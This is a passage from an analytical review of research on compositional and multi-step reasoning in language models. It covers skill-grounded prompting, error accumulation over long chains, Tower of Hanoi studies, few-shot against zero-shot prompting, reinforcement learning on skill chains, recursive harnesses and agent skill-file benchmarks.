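Naming the skills may have helped as well, but it cannot explain the whole difference. With Chen and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt, which names no skills, ChatGPT got 72.5% or 85% of twelve-word lists right, depending on which of their two reported scores is correct. Neither group tested the other's prompt, so it is not known how much the running list, the spacing and the names each contributed.

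A running list also makes it harder to distinguish copying from learning. At each step, the model repeats the line above and adds one letter, so a model that copies this form as many times as the problem requires is carrying out the procedure. In Stechly and colleagues' format, the final step gets harder with each additional word, so a pattern learned from three-word examples is a poor guide to 20-word problems.

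### Slips that add up

A model that has learned a procedure can still fail on long problems if it sometimes makes mistakes. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, the model solves an n-step problem with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 12 steps | 100 steps | 255 steps | 1,023 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 37% | 8% | 0.003% |
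| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Dziri and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for lucky recoveries. Let ε be the chance of a slip at each step, and let c be the highest chance that a wrong value becomes right again by accident. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)·sₙ₋₁ + c·(1 − sₙ₋₁).

As n grows, this upper limit on accuracy falls towards c/(c + ε), which is about 17% with a 5% chance of a slip and a 1% chance of recovery.

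Researchers compared each value in a model's written solution with the correct one to see where errors came from. A local error is a value miscalculated from correct inputs, and a propagation error is a value calculated correctly from an input that was already wrong. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, both for GPT-4 with examples in the prompt and for a GPT-3 model trained on worked solutions. The models could therefore usually do single steps, but their early mistakes made later values wrong.

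But other results in the same paper look more like copying. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and it was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Including worked solutions in the training data did not change this. The partial calculations needed for a new problem had appeared in training more often when the models solved the problem than when they got it wrong. In one setting, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps, so the model often did not get its answer from those steps.

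The formula pⁿ is only a rough guide. If ChatGPT's chain-of-thought score on twelve-word lists was 72.5%, the formula predicts 7% on hundred-word lists, and if it was 85%, the formula predicts 26%. The actual score on hundred-word lists was 56%, so slips must be more common in some answers than in others. The formula also doesn't account for deliberate checking. If a model with 99% accuracy per step caught and corrected nine out of ten slips, its accuracy would rise to 99.9% per step, and its chance of solving a hundred-step problem would rise from 37% to 90%.

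Stechly and colleagues infer from their arithmetic results that the models failed to learn the algorithm from the examples. They reject the explanation that small errors accumulated, because all five models they tested solved every one of the 118 possible problems in which one operation on two single digits gives a single digit.

That inference is premature, because each step in a nested expression requires more than calculating a sum. The model must also find the innermost brackets and copy the rest of the expression with the new value in place. Miscopying was the main error in long additions, and a test of isolated sums cannot detect it. If the model copied and calculated correctly in 98% of steps, it would solve 56% of problems with 29 operations.

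For 20 blocks, the stacking prompt calls for about 77 lines: 20 to check which block goes at the bottom, 19 to place the others and 38 to list the actions. A model that got 99% of these lines right would fail on more than half of such problems, so falling accuracy alone can't show whether the model learned the procedure.

### An algorithm in the prompt

A more direct test is to give the model the whole algorithm. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 and ten need 1,023. The other puzzle was Checker Jumping, in which red and blue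 pieces on a line swap sides.

Without the algorithm, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, and models began to fail at seven or eight. Adding the algorithm to the prompt did not improve performance on either puzzle, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues find this surprising because carrying out a known method should take much less work than discovering one.

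The Tower of Hanoi is so well known that models had probably learned its algorithm in training, in which case the prompt added nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues added Checker Jumping to answer this objection, since it appears to be less familiar. The result suggests that something other than not knowing the method held the models back. It is weaker evidence about prompts such as SKiC, because the answer format is a list of moves that never records where the disks are, so it has nothing like the running list of letters.

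Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised three objections to the study:

- Long solutions strain the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 disks or perhaps 13, and models sometimes state that they are stopping early to keep the answer short.
- A third puzzle, River Crossing, included impossible problems. With a boat for three, six or more pairs of people cannot cross under the rules, yet the study counted these cases as failures.
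- Models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves. He ran only a few trials.

The objection is correct that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped them. They reply that models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They have the better argument on output length. With eight disks, models made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves, far below any output limit, and truncation would not explain a wrong move. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's output did not prevent the collapse either.

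The program test shows that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out. Printing the moves for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, so writing a program also avoids the difficult part of the task.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output-length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position the model had reached. In ten attempts per size, the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model in dialogue did worse. They began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal. On River Crossing, Gemini solved problems with a hundred pairs and a boat for four, but found four or five pairs with a boat for three much harder, so the puzzle's difficulty did not come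 from the number of moves.

In Shojaee and colleagues' results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before the fiftieth with twelve. If errors came at a constant rate, the first one should appear at about the same point with either number of disks. The model seems to apply the method less consistently when the problem is larger, even though each move follows the same rule.

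### Long chains in later models

Later studies found similar limits. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) puts the limit for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 at roughly seven or eight disks when they write the whole solution in one pass. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a group of models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles and reports failures as complexity increases.

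*LEAD* (2026) returns to the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, again with the best strategy in the prompt, and describes the obstacle as a "no-recovery bottleneck", which means that c is close to zero in Dziri and colleagues' formula. The model must write both the move and the resulting position, so readers can tell whether it chose the wrong move or updated the position wrongly, which they can't do when answers list only moves.

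Accuracy declines similarly on logical deduction. Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, tested eight reasoning models from five families on problems in Prolog, a programming language for logic. The hardest problems needed 22 levels of deduction in 62,000 tokens. Every model's accuracy fell to chance as the depth grew. Occasional mistakes alone are unlikely to explain this, since a model that got 99% of steps right would still solve about 80% of problems with 22 steps. But these models also had to find the relevant rules in a long text, which a prompt with a short skill list does not require.

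*SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026) tests reasoning models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Giving the models planning software improved their results only modestly. Monti and colleagues suggest that longer thinking alone may not fix the models' difficulty with tracking positions over many simple steps.

Google and OpenAI have since replaced Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, so the exact limits have probably moved.

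### Can the model state the rule?

Xu and colleagues ask a model to write down the rule behind a set of examples. Each example turns a string of four letters into a four-by-four grid of dots and stars. Each letter controls four cells of the grid and can take two values, so there are 16 possible strings. The model sees all 16 with their grids and has to write a program that describes how to produce the grids.

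The score measures how well the program compresses the examples. A program that uses the rule needs eight entries, one for each value of each letter. Each entry links one letter to four cells, for a total of 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 items. A program that lists the examples needs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320 items. Each wrong grid adds 20 items. The score is 100 at 40 items and falls linearly to 0 at 320 or more. For example, a program with 60 items and two wrong grids counts as 100 items and scores 100 × (320 − 100)/280, or about 79.

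The table gives average scores for five models from 2024 and 2025, grouped by which cells each letter controls. In the last column, each letter still controls one row, but the rows are in a random order.

| Model | A row | A square block | A column | Scattered cells | Shuffled rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 | 76.6 |
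| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rule has the same structure in every column, and the 16 examples always contain enough information to find it. Reasoning models found it when a letter's cells were adjacent in the text, as in a row, and mostly missed it when the cells were scattered. We would expect this if the models rely on familiar layouts.

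The programs failed in two ways. Some were short but wrong because the model guessed a simple rule that the examples did not support. Others were correct but only listed the examples. For scattered cells, o3-mini's programs got almost every grid right but still scored 0.7. A model could know the rule and still write out a list, so a low score does not prove that it failed to find the rule.

When Xu and colleagues described the scattered-cell rule in plain words, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning on wrote a correct program every time, so the difficulty was in working out the rule from examples.

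Models can also produce right answers without stating a compact rule. With eight of the 16 examples in the prompt, the same DeepSeek model predicted 87% of the unseen grids correctly when letters controlled blocks, but its rule score was 1.9. When letters controlled columns, it predicted 53% correctly and scored zero on the rule. Across models, Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between prediction accuracy and rule score. A correct answer to a new combination is therefore weak evidence that the model could explain how the parts fit together.

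A SKiC prompt is less demanding than this test because its skills and composite examples spell out most of the rule. The model still has to work out how many times to repeat each step and carry out the steps without error.

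## Do newer models still need skills and examples in the prompt?

Almost all of SKiC's measured gains come from models released in 2022 and 2023. Newer models have trained on enormous numbers of written-out solutions, often with rewards for correct answers. If that training taught them what earlier models had to learn from the prompt, adding a list of skills and a few worked solutions may only make the prompt longer.

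### Worked examples against a plain instruction

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without worked examples on GSM8K and MATH, the two sets of maths problems that Chen and colleagues also used. It tested the open models Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Gemma 2 and Ministral-8B. Prompts with examples usually contained eight. Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the comparison tests what worked examples add to that instruction.

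On GSM8K, the prompt without examples did best when the scoring program looked for the answer in a box. The examples had seemed to help under the usual scoring programs, which take the last number in the output as the answer and can miss a boxed one. This comparison corrected only the zero-shot scores, which was unfair to the few-shot prompts, but Cheng and colleagues corrected all the scores in their later tests and still found no benefit. Across seven ways of choosing the eight examples, most few-shot scores were level with the zero-shot score or below it. When they varied the number of examples, the best few-shot prompts beat the zero-shot prompt by only about 0.2 points on GSM8K, and nearly all the few-shot prompts scored below it on MATH.

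Cheng and colleagues conclude that examples mainly show these models how to format the answer. Under the original scoring, examples raised accuracy even when the researchers blanked out the question and reasoning and left only the closing phrase "So the answer is".

The exceptions were weaker models. Llama 2 and the first Qwen model, both with 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion all solved significantly more problems with examples. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters did best without any, so a model's training mattered more than its size. Examples written by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max usually worked slightly better than the ordinary ones. With six of Qwen2.5-Max's solutions in the prompt, the largest Qwen2.5 model scored higher on MATH than it did without examples.

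Cheng and colleagues also replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX", which barely lowered accuracy in most settings. They infer that strong models largely ignore the examples, but their error counts suggest that the examples still have some effect. On the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 91 wrong both with and without examples, 92 wrong only without them and 91 wrong only with them. The examples changed the outcome on about one problem in seven, and the gains and losses cancelled out. A model that ignored the examples completely would have made the same mistakes both times, though any change of wording might shift the errors this much.

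School maths is also where one would expect examples to matter least, because models have been trained on so much of it. In the tasks with invented word endings or with asterisks and hash signs, a model needs a definition or an example, because training can't teach it what the symbols mean in a particular prompt.

Examples also matter more when they teach an unusual way of working. In *EffiReason-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B between one and twelve examples from tests of maths, common sense and logic. Deleting or reordering steps in the examples, or altering their numbers, did little harm to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting but more to two methods that ask for very short drafts or sketches in place of full reasoning. A third method, in which the model writes an outline and then fills it in, improved on three of the four tests with more examples. A SKiC prompt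 also asks for an unusual format, in which the model names a skill at each step, so its examples might still be necessary to get that format, even from a model that could solve the problem without it.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found a significant loss of accuracy in models trained specifically to reason when the prompt contained worked examples from the dataset. Examples that a model had written itself did not bring the most advanced reasoning model up to its zero-shot score either, and an instruction to think step by step added very little. The paper's explanation is that examples guide the model but also distract it with matching their style and format, and this distraction outweighs the guidance once the guidance helps little.

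If few-shot chain-of-thought prompting holds a model back, using it as the baseline exaggerates the benefit of any method that beats it. SKiC's leads on GSM8K and MATH were measured against few-shot chain-of-thought prompts. Those prompts may not have held the models back, since they were not reasoning models, but a repeat of the experiment today would need a zero-shot baseline.

Examples have stayed more useful outside maths. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), which covers text classification, four examples improved scores in most settings. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, examples raised its score by 10.3 points on detecting sarcasm and 7.8 on classifying news articles, but lowered it by about four points on classifying questions by type. Larger models gained less. The boundary between sarcasm and sincerity depends partly on who labelled the data, so examples can give a model information it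 could not work out by reasoning.

### Grounded steps as training data

One way to keep the benefit of a prompt without its length is to use the prompt to make training data. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 solve GSM8K problems with a SKiC prompt, so that its solutions named the skill used in each step. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on these solutions, and fine-tuned other copies on ordinary chain-of-thought solutions from GPT-4. They then tested the models on the harder MATH problems with no examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage solved.

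| Llama 2 model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary steps | Grounded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.5 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| 13 billion parameters | 3.9 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| 70 billion parameters | 13.5 | 14.1 | 18.5 |

Grounded steps did better at every size, by 2.4, 3.0 and 4.4 points. On 5,000 test problems, those gains are about 120, 150 and 220 problems, too many to be explained by the choice of problems. But each score seems to come from a single training run, and the two sets of solutions may differ in more than the skill names. As in the prompting experiments, the gain could have come from finer steps, if GPT-4 wrote them under the SKiC prompt.

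ChatGPT gained only about three points on MATH from a SKiC prompt written for GSM8K, so carrying the format over to harder problems helped about as much in a prompt as in training. Even the best of these models failed on four problems in five. Grade-school solutions contain no trigonometry or matrices, so naming the skills in them cannot teach the missing ones.

### Training on skills or on combinations

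Current models also learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. As with the skill list in a prompt, the question is whether the model should practise each skill alone or practise them together.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* using data structures, which programs use to organise information. A single insertion or deletion counts as one skill, and a chain applies several to the same structure. For example, with positions counted from zero, inserting 4 at position 1 of the list 3, 8, 5 gives 3, 4, 8, 5, and then deleting position 0 gives 4, 8, 5. One copy of Qwen3-4B was trained only on single operations and another only on chains, for the same number of steps. Both were rewarded only for a correct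 final answer. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

Practice on single operations usually improved single operations, but it helped only slightly on chains of insertions and hardly at all on chains that mixed insertions with deletions. Practice on chains improved the chains and preserved or improved performance on single operations. The same pattern appeared on mixed chains with OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in a small trial with requests that needed one or several calls to outside programs.

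The gap was widest on a task that branches. The model had to divide a row of numbers in half repeatedly, summarise each part, and then merge the summaries. All the copies could do the separate steps almost perfectly. As the rows grew, the copy that had practised only those steps fell to nearly zero on the whole task. The copy that had practised the whole task did much better, though it also declined steeply. A chain contains several operations, so the second copy got more practice at each training step. The extra practice might explain some of its lead on insertions, but it can hardly explain its lead here, where there was almost no room to improve on the separate steps.

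He and colleagues offer a formula for why skills learned alone carry over so poorly:

P(failure on a chain) ≤ C · ε.

Here ε is the error rate on single operations, and C measures how rarely the single-operation practice includes the situations that arise in a chain. For a chain of T steps, C is at least T, and it equals T only when the practice contains those situations in the same proportions as the chains. In that case, with ten steps and a 1% error rate, the limit on failure is 10%. But if some situation arises in every chain and makes up only one in a thousand practice problems, C is at least 1,000, and at the same error rate the formula gives no useful limit.

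A constructed example shows that the worst case can occur. Suppose a model has to insert the numbers 1 to 20 into a list in order, and it gets every insertion right except the last. Its error rate on single insertions is 5%, but it fails on every chain. Branching adds another difficulty because the model has to choose which branch to work on next, which single operations don't require. A model could then perform each skill perfectly and still fail the whole problem.

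The mathematics is about training, but it suggests what a composite example adds to a prompt. The example shows a skill applied to the output of another skill, as the model will have to do, whereas a simple example usually shows the skill applied to a fresh input.

Training on chains did not teach the model skills that the chains lacked. He et al. trained a model to build search trees from single numbers, then tested it on trees of two-dimensional points, which require splitting the points along one dimension at a time. They also trained on graphs of numbers and tested on graphs that require computing distances in a plane, and they rewrote the tree and graph tasks as stories about medical appointments and space travel. Accuracy rose only slightly on any of these tests, while training directly on the two-dimensional tasks raised accuracy far more.

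In one side experiment, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on worked solutions that state the whole list after every operation, much as a SKiC prompt does. The copy did well at the lengths it had trained on but much worse on longer problems, where reinforcement learning held up better. In early trials, requiring the model to report its intermediate results in a fixed format consistently lowered accuracy. They suspect that the format interferes with the model's self-correction. If so, a prompt that dictates the form of every step could hurt a current model in a way that it did not hurt ChatGPT in 2023.

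### Rewards for the whole answer

The second study of this kind, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, used the older benchmarks SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B first learned by imitating correct outputs. Some copies then continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded an exactly correct output with one and anything else with zero. The table gives the percentage of test items each got right.

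| Test | Llama, imitation | Llama, with rewards | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" in new combinations | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new query structures | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| CFQ, average of three tests | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

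Rewards raised scores everywhere, usually by one to four points and by more on SCAN's longer commands. Partial credit for the right parts and the right arrangement increased Llama's score on those commands further, to 23.4%, but made little difference elsewhere.

Most of the improvement on the longer commands came from ranking correct answers higher. On a single try, the imitation-trained model was right 11.0% of the time, and the model trained with partial credit was right 23.9% of the time. With ten tries, they produced at least one right answer for 23.8% and 24.4% of commands, respectively. The imitation-trained model could already produce nearly all the same answers, but it tended to rank others higher. On CFQ and GeoQuery, its mistakes also contained more of the sequences that were common in its training data. Reinforcement learning made the model copy familiar patterns less, but there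 was little sign that it enabled the model to solve commands it previously couldn't.

After training on the SCAN length test's 16,990 training commands, neither model scored above 24%. Least-to-most prompting had nearly solved the test in 2022, with some help from its shorthand for long answers. Its prompt also included a few examples of breaking a command into shorter ones, which evidently taught something that the training data, containing only commands and their translations, did not.

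By design, every part and every rule of combination in the test items also occurs in training, so the tests cannot show whether reinforcement learning would help when a skill is missing. The results on two-dimensional trees suggest it would not help much.

### Software that divides the problem

A different approach leaves the splitting to a program. A harness is the software around a language model that sets the text in each call to the model and runs the model's tool calls. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, study a harness called the Recursive Language Model, which keeps the input in a file outside the model's context. The main model writes code that can read parts of the file and call further copies of the model as functions.

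Suppose the file contains thousands of questions, and the task is to count how many are about places. The main model can write a short program that cuts the file into pieces, has a fresh copy of the model label the questions in each piece, and adds up the labels. If the file is eight times as long, the program makes eight times as many calls on pieces of the same size. Each call is therefore familiar to the model, even though the whole problem is larger than any in training. Zhang and colleagues call this being "locally in-distribution".

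They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on longer ones.

| Task set | Length in training | Length in testing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 32,000–64,000 tokens | 2–4 million tokens | 64 |
| Ada-LEval | 8,000 | 128,000 | 16 |
| LongBenchPro | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 |
| OOLONG | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8,000 | 32,000 | 4 |
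| GraphWalks | up to 128,000 | 256,000–1 million | 2–8 |

The model without a harness often did better on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones. With the Recursive Language Model, scores on long tasks closely tracked scores on short ones as they rose. When ordinary code could solve a task, such as following links in a graph, a simpler harness that could not call further copies of the model also generalised well. The extra calls mattered for tasks like labelling questions, where each piece needs a judgement that code cannot make.

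Training also carried over to new subject matter when the solution had the same structure. A model trained to rank texts by writing style did better at ranking maths problems by similarity. These tests resemble the last-letter task more than the SCAN test with "jump", because the procedure stays the same while its length or content changes.

Zhang and colleagues also tried eight harder benchmarks that did not directly share a structure with the six training tasks. The table gives the average scores.

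| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| After reinforcement learning on tailored artificial tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| After fine-tuning on solutions to tailored artificial tasks | – | 58.5 |

The short tasks added 7.0 points for the weaker model and 2.4 for the stronger one. For the weaker model, this gain only made up for the points it had lost by using the harness. So the ratio of 64 holds when the same program also solves the longer problem, and the benefit is much smaller when it doesn't.

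The best result took more direct help. Zhang and colleagues gave Anthropic's Opus 5.5 a separate sample of each benchmark and had it write a program that would solve the problems, then build artificial tasks with different content that the same program would solve. They gave the main model the program as a hint, collected 8,015 of its solutions, and fine-tuned it on them. Its average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5, and it finished in about a third as many turns. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on grounded solutions works the same way, in that a prompt demonstrating the method is used to produce the training data and is then dropped. A person or a stronger model still had to supply the method for combining the skills.

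Their last experiment tests composition more directly. They picked 87 tasks that the fine-tuned model solved 97.5% of the time and joined them into chains of four, where each answer unlocked the next task. They then tried to get the model to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the whole harness. The table gives the percentage of chains in which the model solved all four tasks.

| | No guidance | Hint in the prompt | Trained to pass the rest on |
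|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3 | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| The fine-tuned version | 55.2 | 47.2 | 77.5 |

The hint in the prompt made both models worse. Training greatly improved the fine-tuned model but made the ordinary model even worse. The ordinary model solved the 87 tasks only 57.7% of the time, so learning how to hand work over may have helped little when the model often failed at the work itself. A model that solves each task 97.5% of the time should complete four in a row about 90% of the time, so even the best version did worse on combined tasks than its single-task accuracy predicts. But a hint provides much less than a pair of worked examples, so the result does not show that a SKiC prompt would have failed here.

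A grounded prompt keeps everything in the model's context, but the model has to copy its own running results. A harness removes the copying errors by having a program store those results and count the repetitions exactly. However, each model call receives only what the program passes to it, so a harness can lose context when the program cuts the input in the wrong place, as happened in Bu and colleagues' pipelines.

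A harness also helps only if the model uses it. The ordinary Qwen3.8-27B called copies of itself in 43% of its attempts on the eight benchmarks, and the fine-tuned version did so in 97%.

### Skill files

The closest everyday counterparts to the SKiC skill list are now the skill files that AI agents load when needed. Every major agent harness includes them, according to *SkillBuffBench* (2026). A skill file might set out how a particular company formats its accounts or how a laboratory analyses a sample. The case for putting such skills in a prompt is stronger than it was for grade-school maths, because a model cannot have learned a private procedure in training, and practice on other skills transfers poorly to new ones.

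*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well such files work. Each task combines an instruction, a working environment, the relevant skill files and an automatic check of the result. The tasks range from science and finance to software and office work. The benchmark has changed quickly. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) uses version 1.1, which has 87 tasks. Only 79 of them were among the 86 tasks in an earlier snapshot, and the instructions, files or environments of some of those 79 had since changed, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

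A benchmark that supplies the right skill file for each task also leaves out part of the difficulty, because in practice an agent has to choose from whatever files its user has installed and may remember earlier work. *SkillBuffBench* therefore tests each model with no skill file, with a hand-picked file, and with a library from which the agent chooses for itself. It runs each condition with and without memory and under four harnesses, for 24 combinations per model. The tasks come from experts in materials science and biology. The November 2026 paper describes the design, protocol and tasks.

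Comparing the first two conditions would show how much the instructions help, and comparing the last two would show how much performance drops when the agent has to choose a skill. Earlier experiments suggest that this drop can be large, since agents with ten skills often used none of them.

Choosing a skill file is a separate problem from combining several. As with the pairs of written skill documents, combining is hard when one skill works on the result of another. A benchmark would need such tasks to show whether skill files compose, because an agent can solve tasks with independent parts by applying each file separately.

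The three-way comparison also does not isolate grounding. It varies whether the agent has access to a skill, and an agent can follow a file without stating which instruction it is applying. A test of grounding would give every agent the same files and require only some agents to name the relevant instruction at each step. It would also have to check whether those agents followed the instructions they named, since an agent can cite an instruction and then do something else.
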